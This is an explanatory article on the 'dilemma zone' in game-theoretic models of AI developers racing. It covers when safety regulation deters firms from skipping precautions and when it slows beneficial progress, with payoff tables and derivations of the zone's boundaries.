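# The dilemma zone in AI development: when safety regulation deters unsafe racing and when it slows beneficial progress

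## What is the dilemma zone?

The dilemma zone is a range of risk in a game-theoretic model of competition between AI developers. Within that range, every developer would be better off if all of them took safety precautions, but competition leads them to skip the precautions. In the model, whether a safety rule prevents harm or only slows useful work depends mainly on how dangerous it is to skip the precautions and how much time skipping them saves.

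Suppose two firms are racing to build the same AI product. Each can work carefully, running every test at extra expense (SAFE in the model), or work fast and skip the tests (UNSAFE). In this example, careful development takes three years, fast development takes two, and the product is worth $120 million to whoever finishes first. If the firms finish together, they split the money. A firm that skips the tests also faces a setback risk, the probability that something goes wrong and it loses all its gains.

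The model compares earnings per unit of time, so finishing early is an advantage. Two careful firms that each collect $60 million after three years earn $20 million a year each. The other figures below are calculated the same way. All the figures are invented for illustration and exclude the small income that firms earn during the race and the cost of the precautions.

| Setback risk | Each firm, both SAFE | Each firm, both UNSAFE | UNSAFE firm with a SAFE rival | SAFE firm with an UNSAFE rival |
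|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 27 | 54 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

*Expected earnings in millions of dollars a year.*

At a setback risk of 10%, two fast firms expect $27 million a year each, compared with $20 million each if both were careful. Neither has a reason to slow down, and a law that made them run the tests would cost each $7 million a year. This is the innovation zone, where the best policy in the model is to have no safety rule.

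If the risk rises to 60%, the two firms earn $20 million each when both are careful and $12 million each when both go fast. But a firm whose rival is careful earns $24 million instead of $20 million by going fast, and a firm whose rival goes fast earns nothing by staying careful. So the firms are in the dilemma zone, where both go fast even though a rule that held them both to the tests would make both richer.

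At 90%, a firm that dropped its precautions while its rival kept them would expect $6 million a year instead of $20 million, so careful firms stay careful without a rule. In this compliance zone, a safety rule does no harm, but it only requires what firms already do.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the preprint that introduced the three zones, gives numerical boundaries for them. For firms that move one and a half times as fast when they skip precautions, as in the example, the dilemma zone runs from a setback risk of about 33% to about 78%. A firm with a one-in-four chance of losing everything would still fall in the innovation zone, where the advice is not to regulate. The boundaries are this high partly because they are based on developer welfare, the average payoff of the racing firms, which leaves out gains and harms to everyone else.

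*Evolutionary game theory*, a 2023 review that summarises this work, again recommends regulation only in the middle zone. Han and colleagues did allow for some encouragement in the two outer zones. If firms are still experimenting and have not worked out which choice benefits them most, a nudge towards the one they would eventually make can get them there sooner. The preprint warns against rules that push firms the other way.

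The label UNSAFE is slightly misleading, because it means that a firm skips precautions, not that its product will certainly do harm. At a setback risk of 10%, a firm that skips every precaution still avoids a setback nine times out of ten. The risk is proportional to how often a firm skips precautions, so a firm that skips them half the time runs half the risk. SAFE is safer than anything in real engineering, because a firm that always takes precautions has no chance of a setback.

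### Social dilemmas, equilibria and externalities

The middle row of the table shows a social dilemma. Van Lange and colleagues (2013) trace an early formal definition to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who in 1980 set two conditions. Each person has an uncooperative option that gives them the best outcome whatever the others do, and everyone ends up worse off if all choose it than if all cooperate. Going fast at a setback risk of 60% meets both conditions. The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game with the same structure.

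When both firms go fast, they are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium is stable but need not be good for anyone. Dawes called a bad one a "deficient equilibrium".

Some races have more than one equilibrium, which complicates the upper part of the dilemma zone. At a setback risk of 70%, a firm that goes fast against a careful rival expects $18 million a year, less than the $20 million it would get by staying careful, so two careful firms would stay careful. But two fast firms would also stay fast, since the first to slow down would earn nothing. To choose between these equilibria, the model uses risk dominance, which selects the action that earns more on average against a rival equally likely to be careful or fast. Speed earns $13.5 million and care earns $10 million, so the model selects speed and the race still counts as a dilemma.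 At a risk of 90%, care still earns $10 million but speed earns only $4.5 million, so the model selects care. The compliance zone is therefore a little less secure than its name suggests, because two firms that both started fast would each have a reason to continue.

The top row of the table also has a counterpart in older theory. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn (1996) described how a Prisoner's Dilemma changes as the shared benefit of cooperating shrinks. Once that benefit is worth less than what players give up to produce it, universal defection is best for the group and for each member. He called this the altruist's dilemma because it is a problem only for altruistic players. A safety rule in the innovation zone puts firms in the altruists' position by making them all cooperate at a loss.

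This possibility distinguishes the AI race from the problems that cooperation researchers usually study. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, more cooperation is always better for the group, so a regulator who punishes defectors can err only in how much to punish, whereas in the AI race the regulator can also punish the wrong behaviour. Han, Santos and colleagues (2021) conclude in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that this makes rewards and punishments much harder to get right. In their simulations, always penalising risk-takers stifled beneficial innovation wherever the gain from speed outweighed the risk.

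In the basic model of the dilemma zone, the case for regulation rests entirely on the interests of the firms that would have to obey it. A setback hurts only the firm that cut corners, and the only other harm is to the careful rival that loses the prize. The case therefore does not depend on externalities, which are among the main reasons that governments intervene in markets. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) defines an externality as an effect that a decision to consume, produce or invest has on people who are not directly involved. Pollution is the usual example, and an AI accident that injured the public would be another.

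### Firms that copy success

The table shows what each firm would earn, but not how firms choose. Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to model that. The theory began in biology, but the "evolution" can also be cultural, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). In the AI race, it means that firms imitate one another.

In outline, the preprint simulates a population of 100 developers that race against one another in pairs. Occasionally, one developer compares its earnings with another's. The higher the other's earnings are relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy the other's approach. Developers also sometimes try a different approach at random. No developer works out an optimal plan, but approaches that pay well spread and the rest die out. Competition "selects" the approach that prevails over the long run.

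Han and colleagues gave the developers three options: always take precautions, never take them, or start carefully and then copy their rival's previous move. The third is a familiar way to sustain cooperation in repeated games, since it answers bad behaviour in kind. It made little difference in a short race, because a fast rival wins before retaliation can have much effect. With a setback risk of 60%, developers that never took precautions came to dominate the population. At 90%, those that always took precautions and those that did so conditionally became dominant instead.

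Imitation seems a fair description of how firms behave in a crowded industry where many of them can see what works for others. It less clearly describes a few large laboratories that plan years ahead and watch each other closely.

### Where the model came from

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts released the preprint in 2019 and published the article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. Calls to restrain AI were multiplying at the time. Scientists had signed open letters against autonomous weapons, and groups in Montreal and Barcelona had issued declarations on the ethical use of AI. The four researchers took seriously the worry that competitors would neglect safety to be first. Because nobody had good data on how such a race unfolds, they argued that a theoretical model was needed to work out when rules would help.

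They also worried that rules could backfire. In an article in The Conversation, members of the team wrote that heavy-handed regulation might block benefits such as better cancer diagnosis and climate modelling, and that regulation might prevent harms such as discrimination and autonomous weapons. They added that there are hundreds of AI races, some between companies and some between countries, with different goals and lengths.

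The model's results depend heavily on how long the race lasts. The zones described so far apply to what the preprint calls the early regime, in which races are short enough that the final prize far outweighs the income a developer earns along the way. For general readers, the team contrasted short "AI sprints", which it would make sense to regulate, with long "AI marathons", which need regulation less urgently. This contrast is easier to remember than the preprint but omits its main qualification. According to the preprint, a sprint needs a safety rule only if it falls in the dilemma zone, and low-risk sprints should be left unregulated.

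The 2020 article *To Regulate or Not* gives a reason to study the AI race even if talk of one is exaggerated. It cites the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology that a belief about a situation, true or not, can become real through its consequences. A company that wrongly thinks its rivals are cutting corners may start a race by cutting corners itself.

The race model is openly simplified. The preprint's subtitle refers to "the race for AI supremacy", but by 2020 this had become "an Idealised AI Race". The model omits, among other things, the chance that unsafe conduct, once detected, delays the whole field, and the effect of public trust on the pace of development. It also treats each goal as the prize of one race, although artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks, might require developers to solve several separate problems on different timescales.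 The idealised race is still used in research. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had human participants play a version of it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The preprint explains the missing data by citing an older problem in technology policy, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can control a technology while it is young, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

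The preprint uses only the part about knowledge, which is that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely adopted. Researchers therefore have to use a model in place of observation. Two years later, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) gave both parts in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* and admitted that the problem applies to their own advice. A regulator who wants to punish corner-cutting only where it does damage has to know the setback risk and the speed advantage beforehand, and these are hardest to estimate when a technology is new.

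The zones are hard to use in practice because the model can show how firms would behave at a given level of risk, but not what the level is. In the example above, a regulator who imposes the tests because they believe the risk is 60%, when it is really 10%, costs each firm $7 million a year. A regulator who doesn't impose them because they believe the risk is 10%, when it is really 60%, costs each firm $8 million a year. These figures don't support either regulating or waiting as a general rule.

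Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite the dilemma. They included choosing technologies whose mistakes people can later correct, keeping several technical options open so that society does not depend on one, and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. The same complaint could be made about the preprint, which uses Collingridge's diagnosis but leaves out his remedies.

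The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes a closely related problem for policymakers, which it calls the "evidence dilemma." AI capabilities are advancing rapidly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, much as Collingridge feared, but acting too early can entrench ineffective rules.

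## How are the boundaries of the zone calculated?

The dilemma zone starts at the setback risk above which firms get higher payoffs if all of them are SAFE than if all are UNSAFE. It ends at the risk above which imitation favours SAFE behaviour. Both boundaries are calculated from four payoffs, those of a SAFE or an UNSAFE firm against a SAFE or an UNSAFE rival.

### The payoff matrix

In the model of Han and colleagues, two firms develop AI in a series of rounds. A SAFE firm needs W rounds on average to finish, while an UNSAFE firm works s times as fast and needs W/s. As in the $120 million race, the winner takes the prize, B, and tied firms split it. The full model adds two smaller amounts in each round: the firms share an income b from their existing AI products, in proportion to their speed, and a SAFE firm pays c for its precautions.

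The simplest version of the matrix comes from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a follow-up by the same team (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). This version leaves out the chance that someone catches an UNSAFE firm. In most of the preprint's two-firm simulations, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5, in arbitrary units. Two SAFE firms earn 1 each per round, because each receives half of the income and pays for its precautions. Two UNSAFE firms earn 2 each. When the firms differ, the UNSAFE firm earns 2.4 and the SAFE firm 0.6.

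These round-by-round figures contain no dilemma. A firm earns more by going fast whatever its rival does, and two fast firms also earn more than two careful ones. Fernández Domingos and Han, who used the same figures in their experiment, identify this as Deadlock, a game in which the selfish choice is also the best one for the pair. Any conflict between the firms' private and shared interests must come from the setback risk.

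The full payoffs also include the prize, divided by the number of rounds it took to win. Two SAFE firms each collect half the prize after W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. An UNSAFE firm that beats a SAFE one collects the whole prize after W/s rounds, or sB/W per round. The model then multiplies everything an UNSAFE firm earns by 1 − p_r, its chance of avoiding a setback.

| Firm and rival | Average payoff per round | At p_r = 60% | At p_r = 90% |
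|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE against SAFE | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51 | 51 |
| SAFE against UNSAFE | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE against SAFE | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| UNSAFE against UNSAFE | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) | 30.8 | 7.7 |

*Payoffs for B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, without detection.*

With these values the prize is worth 100 per round and ordinary income only 4, so the race is in the early regime. The terms in b and c barely affect the result, so the derivations below drop them. The detection probability also drops out, because in this model a firm caught playing UNSAFE loses only that round's income. It would matter if the firm faced a fine large enough to reduce the prize.

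### The lower boundary

Two SAFE firms do better than two UNSAFE firms when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W)

Dividing both sides by B/(2W) leaves 1 > s(1 − p_r), which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s

The right-hand side is the share of development time that a firm saves by skipping precautions. At s = 1.5, a firm that skips them finishes in two-thirds of the time, saving a third. Firms therefore gain from everyone skipping precautions only if they lose fewer than a third of their prizes to setbacks. This approximation leaves out ordinary income and the cost of precautions, but including them only moves the boundary from 33.3% to 33.8%.

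The model measures payoffs per round, which is a more questionable step. Two UNSAFE firms split the same prize as two SAFE firms would, only sooner. The model counts a prize won in two years as worth one and a half times the same prize won in three. That makes sense if the winner can go straight on to another race of equal value, but less sense if the race happens only once.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows how much the boundary depends on this step. All its players go through the same number of rounds, nine on average, and the prize counts once per race. Two SAFE players expect 59 units each over the race, and two UNSAFE players expect 68 × (1 − p_r). It is therefore better for everyone to play SAFE once the risk exceeds 13.2%, compared with 33% in the original model at the same speed advantage. The innovation zone below 13.2% exists only because UNSAFE players earn more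 in each round, and the boundary would fall towards zero if the prize were much larger. The original model's large innovation zone, where regulation is not advised, comes almost entirely from the higher payoffs for finishing early.

### How imitation selects a strategy

The lower boundary concerns what is good for the firms. To find the upper one, the model has to predict what they will do, and for that it needs an exact rule for imitation. It uses one analysed by Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. When one firm compares itself with another, it copies the other firm's strategy with probability

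1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other firm's payoff − own payoff)))

This is the Fermi function from statistical physics. The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoffs influence a firm's choice to copy a rival. If β is zero, the firm has a 50% chance of copying the rival, whatever their payoffs. If β is very large, it always copies a more successful rival and never a less successful one.

Han and colleagues mostly set β at 0.1. If the setback risk is 60% and almost every firm is UNSAFE, an UNSAFE firm earns about 30.8 and a SAFE firm 0.6. A SAFE firm that compares itself with an UNSAFE one then copies it about 95% of the time, and an UNSAFE firm that compares itself with a SAFE one copies it about 5% of the time. These occasional mistakes matter a great deal at higher setback risks.

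A firm's payoff depends on the mix of strategies around it, so the same strategy can do well in one population and badly in another. The risk-dominance test compares the strategies only in an even mix, where the better strategy is the one whose payoffs against the two kinds of rival have the larger sum.

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) proved in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* that, in large populations, the half-and-half case determines which strategy is more common. The payoff advantage of one strategy over the other changes at a constant rate as more firms adopt it. If the two strategies earn the same at the halfway point, the pull towards UNSAFE when 30 firms in 100 are SAFE is as strong as the pull towards SAFE when 70 are. The population then spends equal time on each side of the halfway point, and any increase in SAFE's payoffs makes it spend more time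 with SAFE in the majority.

The proof holds for every value of β and for any rate at which firms try strategies at random. This is useful because nobody has measured either quantity in the AI industry.

### The upper boundary

In the early regime, a SAFE firm earns B/(2W) against a SAFE rival and almost nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE firm that escapes a setback earns sB/W against a SAFE rival and sB/(2W) against an UNSAFE one. SAFE is risk-dominant when

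B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W)

which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from how the firms divide the prize. An UNSAFE firm wins the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one, while a SAFE firm wins half against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. Summed over the two kinds of rival, an UNSAFE firm wins three times as much as a SAFE firm, even before accounting for its speed.

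| Speed advantage (s) | Lower boundary | Upper boundary | Width of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 44 percentage points |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 33 percentage points |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 22 percentage points |

The zone's width is 2/(3s). A larger speed advantage moves the zone up the risk scale and narrows it, because the lower boundary rises faster than the upper one. In the model, the time saved benefits all the firms, so speed becomes more worthwhile as it becomes more tempting. At a setback risk of 60%, firms are in the dilemma zone if haste makes them twice as fast, and in the innovation zone if it makes them three times as fast.

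The formula gives an odd result when the speed gain is small. For firms that gain only 1% in speed by skipping precautions, the zone runs from a risk of 1% to a risk of 67%, wider than any in the table. A firm would apparently accept a two-in-three chance of ruin to move 1% faster, because in the matrix whichever firm is ahead wins the entire prize, however small its lead. This winner-takes-all assumption accounts for most of the upper boundary's height, and speed for relatively little. If second place were worth nearly as much as first, hardly any firms would run such a risk for a 1% lead.

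For a speed advantage of 1.5, the formulas agree with the simulations published by Han and colleagues, in which UNSAFE firms prevailed at a setback risk of 60% but not at 90%. The simulations included a 50% chance of detection in each round and some firms that matched their rivals' behavior, but neither moved the boundaries appreciably. This agreement shows that the approximations are sound, but it doesn't test the assumptions, because the simulations share them.

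The predicted behaviour changes abruptly around the upper boundary. Individual comparisons between firms are noisy, but the noise largely cancels out over a population of 100. Antal and colleagues' formula for populations whose firms rarely experiment gives the long-run odds that the industry is SAFE at any given moment. With the payoffs in the matrix above, these odds are even at the boundary and tens of thousands to one in favour when the setback risk is one percentage point higher.

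The boundary also depends on the number of firms in the industry. The finite-population correction in Antal and colleagues' exact test shifts it by less than half a percentage point when there are 100 firms. But with four firms that race in pairs, the corrected boundary at s = 1.5 is about 87%, compared with 78% for a large population. In an industry this small, an UNSAFE firm looks especially successful because it takes the prize from the same few firms that then compare themselves with it. If frontier AI development resembles this model at all, the formula 1 − 1/(3s) probably understates how far the zone extends. Adding firms to each race, rather than to the industry, also raises the boundary.

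### A prisoner's dilemma below, a coordination problem above

Risk dominance gives a single verdict for the whole zone, but the firms' incentives change partway up. The calculation that follows is not in the preprint, although it uses the preprint's payoffs. It asks when a firm with a SAFE rival gains by going UNSAFE. In the early regime, the answer is when

(1 − p_r) × sB/W > B/(2W)

or, rearranged,

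p_r < 1 − 1/(2s)

This threshold is 67% at a speed advantage of 1.5, 75% at 2 and 83% at 3. A firm facing an UNSAFE rival does better by also choosing UNSAFE at almost any level of risk, because a SAFE firm that loses the race earns almost nothing.

The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma below the threshold and a coordination problem above it, where the best reply is to match the rival. Traulsen and colleagues call this coordination problem by its usual name, the stag hunt. The players do best if all of them cooperate, but nobody wants to be the only one who does. Whatever the speed advantage, the Prisoner's Dilemma takes up the lower three-quarters of the zone and the coordination problem the top quarter.

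The two parts of the zone call for different remedies. At a setback risk of 60%, a firm with a SAFE rival earns 61 by going UNSAFE and 51 by staying SAFE, so it would gain by breaking any agreement on safety. A safety rule at that level of risk would need continuous enforcement. At 70%, the same switch would cut the firm's payoff from 51 to 46. Two firms that trusted each other could then stay SAFE without enforcement, and each would most need a reason to believe that the other will stay SAFE.

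Reaching that state by imitation is much harder. At a risk of 70%, about 82 firms in a population of 100 must already be SAFE before SAFE yields a higher payoff than UNSAFE. Below that number, imitation moves the population towards UNSAFE. The threshold falls as the risk rises, and it reaches half the population at the upper boundary, which is why risk dominance switches from UNSAFE to SAFE there.

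Fernández Domingos and Han found the same structure in their version of the race when they restricted players to always playing SAFE or always playing UNSAFE. Below a risk of 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play UNSAFE. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, everyone playing SAFE is also an equilibrium, and above 92.1% it is the only one. Their thresholds are lower partly because finishing early earns nothing extra in their game. The range in which everyone playing UNSAFE is no longer an equilibrium is also larger than in the original model, because their prize is smaller relative to the income from each round. With the payoffs in the matrix above, everyone playing UNSAFE remains an equilibrium up to a risk of about 99%.

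### Can an UNSAFE industry become SAFE by itself?

Almost all of the compliance zone therefore also has two equilibria. The claim that firms there need no rule holds only if imitation moves them from the bad equilibrium to the good one.

In the model, an industry of UNSAFE firms can become SAFE because firms sometimes copy a less successful rival. At a risk of 90%, an UNSAFE firm that compares itself with the industry's only SAFE firm copies it about one time in three. If enough of these mistakes happen in a row, 18 in 100 firms are SAFE, and from then on SAFE firms do better than UNSAFE ones.

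Such runs of mistakes are rare. The preprint gives a standard formula for the chance that a single newcomer's strategy eventually takes over the population. With the payoffs above, a lone SAFE firm converts an all-UNSAFE industry about once in 6,600 attempts at a setback risk of 90%. At 80%, which is still inside the compliance zone, it does so about once in a quadrillion attempts. Antal and colleagues warn more generally that when selection is strong and experiments are rare, a population with two equilibria can stay in one of them for a very long time. Its long-run average may then not describe anything people would see in their lifetimes.

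This weakens the advice not to regulate in the compliance zone. At a risk of 80%, an industry that started out UNSAFE would in practice stay that way, with each firm earning 15. A rule that moved every firm to SAFE at once would raise that to 51, and the firms would then have no reason to go back. The model's prediction is more useful for an industry that starts out SAFE, or for one where several firms try precautions at the same time. Antal and colleagues expect such experimenting to be fairly common among people, and it would shorten the wait for a switch to SAFE.

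The starting point matters inside the dilemma zone too, though less. At a risk of 70%, a single UNSAFE newcomer turns an all-SAFE industry UNSAFE about once in 1,100 attempts. The industry would eventually become UNSAFE, as expected from risk dominance, but it might stay SAFE for some time first.

### Why answering in kind does not help

The firms that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move play a strategy called tit-for-tat. In the early regime, their presence did not shift either boundary. The follow-up paper contrasts this result with ordinary repeated dilemmas and cites the difference as a reason to look for other remedies, such as rewards and penalties.

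Retaliation is weak because it lowers an UNSAFE firm's payoff by only about a quarter of one percent. Before allowing for setbacks, the firm earns 152.4 per round against a rival that is always SAFE and 152.0 against a tit-for-tat rival, which also works fast from the second round on and takes a larger share of the ordinary income. Retaliating raises the tit-for-tat firm's own payoff from 0.6 to 2.0, still far below the 51 it would have earned in a SAFE race. Retaliation has a larger effect in long races, where ordinary income outweighs the prize.

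A tit-for-tat firm speeds up too late to win the prize back. In the game that Fernández Domingos and Han used, a SAFE move advances a player by one step and an UNSAFE move by one and a half. A tit-for-tat player facing an always-UNSAFE opponent falls half a step behind in the first round. After that, both move at the same speed, so the tit-for-tat player stays half a step behind until the end.

The half-step lead also creates a problem for firms that are always SAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy to the original model that plays UNSAFE in the first round and then copies the other player. Against an always-SAFE opponent, it skips precautions only once and wins by half a step. Because the setback risk is proportional to the share of UNSAFE moves, doing this in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% carries a risk of only 10%. With this strategy available, always being SAFE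 was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they studied. At 90%, the only equilibrium was tit-for-tat with a SAFE start. Tit-for-tat may therefore be necessary to keep firms careful at risk levels above the dilemma zone, even though it does nothing to get them out of the zone.

The original model doesn't let firms play UNSAFE for just one round. If it did, a firm that did so once in a 100-round race would face a setback risk of less than 1%, even in the compliance zone, and would still win the whole prize from an always-SAFE rival. The upper boundary of 1 − 1/(3s) therefore applies to firms that routinely skip precautions, not to a firm that is careful for years and then drops one test to launch ahead of a competitor.

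## What widens, shrinks or reverses the zone?

The boundaries of 33% and 78% apply to two firms in a short race, where a setback ruins only the firm that caused it. Changing those conditions changes the zone a lot. Adding competitors widens it. A longer race shrinks it and, in the published model, eventually reverses it, so that firms are more careful than their own earnings justify.

### More firms in each race

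In a short race among several firms, the UNSAFE firms finish first and split the prize, so a SAFE firm wins something only if all its rivals are SAFE too. The more rivals it has, the more likely it is that at least one is UNSAFE. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of being UNSAFE, a firm with four rivals has a 34% chance of facing at least one UNSAFE rival.

To find the upper boundary for N firms, Han and colleagues gave equal weight to every possible mix of rivals. In a race of five, a SAFE firm wins only if all four rivals are SAFE, and then it gets a fifth of the prize. Averaged over the five possible mixes, its share is 4%. An UNSAFE firm takes the whole prize from four SAFE rivals, half of it if one rival is also UNSAFE, and so on down to a fifth, which averages 46%. In general, the UNSAFE firm wins N × H_N times as much as the SAFE one, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. SAFE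 behaviour therefore prevails when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

For two firms, N × H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. The lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s for any number of firms, because firms that all make the same choice always split the prize equally.

| Firms in the race | Upper boundary of the dilemma zone | Risk below which one firm gains by leaving an all-SAFE race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 67% |
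| 3 | 88% | 78% |
| 5 | 94% | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 93% |

*Short races with a speed advantage of 1.5. The lower boundary is 33% in every row.*

The right-hand column is not in the preprint but follows from the same payoffs. A firm in an all-SAFE race of five expects a fifth of the prize. If it went UNSAFE, it could finish in two-thirds of the time and win the whole prize, so it gains from switching unless the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/(Ns), or 87%. At setback risks between the values in the two columns, firms that trusted one another could stay SAFE without enforcement. This part of the zone covers 11 percentage points with two firms and about 4 with ten.

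Other models also link more competitors to more risk, by different mechanisms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumed that a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. As labs are added, each one bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's illustrative calibration, labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. The finding that individual labs speed up depends on the assumption that each lab's contribution to the danger shrinks as others enter. If that contribution stays fixed, labs may slow down when the field grows beyond three, although total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

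Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead held the industry's total resources fixed and found that dividing them among more firms shifted spending from safety to speed. But when Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the race in groups of three to five, UNSAFE choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models.

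### Longer races

In the preprint's standard short race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and ordinary income is worth 4. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. This is the late regime, where firms care about what they earn during the race.

Two SAFE firms then earn 1 each per round, and two UNSAFE firms earn 2 × (1 − p_r) each, so all-SAFE development is better only when the setback risk is above 50%. Without detection, the general formula for this boundary is 2c/b. It does not include the speed advantage, because two equally fast firms split the same income as two equally slow ones, and the prize is too small for its earlier arrival to matter. The firms gain only the money they save on precautions by going UNSAFE. If precautions cost half as much, the boundary would fall to 25%.

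The behaviour that prevails also changes, because retaliation now works. A tit-for-tat firm earns less than an UNSAFE rival only in the first round, so it loses almost nothing. In the preprint's payoff matrix it earns 2 per round against an UNSAFE rival and 1 against its own kind. An UNSAFE firm earns 2 × (1 − p_r) against either. Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant when

1 + 2 > 4 × (1 − p_r)

or when the risk is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, firms therefore settle on careful development although they would earn more if all of them were careless. At a risk of 40%, for example, they earn 1 each instead of 1.2. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this range should promote risk-taking.

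The change from one regime to the other is gradual:

| Rounds in the race (W) | All-SAFE pays better above | Tit-for-tat prevails over UNSAFE above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% |

*Setback risks calculated from the preprint's payoffs, with B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection.*

The two boundaries cross at about 9,100 rounds, when the prize per round has fallen to roughly a quarter of ordinary income. At that length there is no dilemma in either direction. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advised regulators to establish how long each race is likely to last, because a single rule for all races would work poorly. But the regime also depends on the size of the prize, so a ten-year race for an enormous prize could belong to the early regime, and a two-year race for a modest one to the late regime.

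There is also a problem with the reversal itself. The payoff matrix charges the setback risk only to firms that are always UNSAFE. A tit-for-tat firm facing an UNSAFE rival skips precautions in every round but the first, yet it keeps everything it earns. By the preprint's own rule, under which risk grows with the share of UNSAFE rounds, it should run almost the full risk. Its earnings against an UNSAFE rival would then be 2 × (1 − p_r), and the condition for tit-for-tat to prevail would become

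1 + 2 × (1 − p_r) > 4 × (1 − p_r)

which holds above 50%, exactly where all-SAFE development becomes better for the firms. With this correction, and without detection, lengthening the race shrinks the dilemma zone to nothing but never reverses it. In short races the omission hardly matters, because a tit-for-tat firm that has lost the prize has so little left to lose.

If one accepts the original matrix, the number of competitors has a larger effect in long races. When ordinary income is 6 instead of 4, the reversed dilemma runs from 17% to 33% with two firms and from 17% to 83% with five. The five firms share the same market, but each pays the full cost of its own precautions, so a SAFE firm is left with 0.2 per round, compared with 1.2 before setbacks for an UNSAFE one. This assumes that extra competitors bring in no extra customers.

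### Detection in long races

Detection matters far more in long races than in short ones, because it puts at risk the income a firm earns each round, which in a long race is nearly all its income. Detection also benefits a SAFE firm, which serves the whole market in any round when inspectors catch its UNSAFE rival.

If inspectors catch an UNSAFE firm half the time, a SAFE firm facing an UNSAFE rival earns 1.8 per round instead of 0.6. Before accounting for setbacks, the UNSAFE firm earns 1.2 against a SAFE rival instead of 2.4, and 1.5 against an UNSAFE one instead of 2. Firms that are always SAFE are then risk-dominant even if the setback risk is zero. But two UNSAFE firms would still earn more than two SAFE ones whenever that risk is below 33%.

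This reversed dilemma does not depend on how the matrix treats tit-for-tat firms. It appears once the detection probability exceeds about 18% per round, when always-SAFE firms start to prevail at risk levels where careless development would give everyone a higher payoff. Han and colleagues' claim that firms can be too careful therefore still holds after the correction, but only where someone inspects them.

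Their conclusion about monitoring follows from the same figures. At a setback risk of 10% and no detection, the industry goes UNSAFE and each firm earns 1.8 per round. With 50% detection, it goes SAFE and each firm earns 1. Less monitoring would move the industry back into the innovation zone. Raising the detection probability above 71% would also remove the dilemma, because two UNSAFE firms would then earn less than two SAFE ones even if no setback ever occurred. SAFE would be the best option for everyone, but each firm would still earn 1, because the extra monitoring works only by lowering what UNSAFE firms earn.

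Harsher penalties act like more frequent inspections. When Han and colleagues made a detected firm lose its income for much of the remaining race, the outcome in long races was the same as with certain detection. When the risk of a setback was high, so that careful development was better anyway, average earnings in their simulations were highest at intermediate levels of monitoring.

The case for less monitoring counts only developers' gains and losses, and how much this matters depends on the risk. At a risk of 10%, the case is fairly robust, because harm to outsiders from setbacks would have to be four times the firm's own loss to cancel the gain of 0.8 per round. At 40%, where the original matrix also favours risk-taking, the gain is only 0.2, and harm to outsiders worth a quarter of the firm's own loss would cancel it. The measure also omits any benefit to the public from an earlier finish,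 which is what most people would mean by the value of innovation. In the late regime, the "innovation" that Han and colleagues want to protect is mostly a saving on safety costs.

Firms may be too cautious for reasons unrelated to monitoring. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may delay entering a market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost, which leaves too few willing to go first. Firms in the same model can also race to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more alike.

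### Setbacks that also hit the rival

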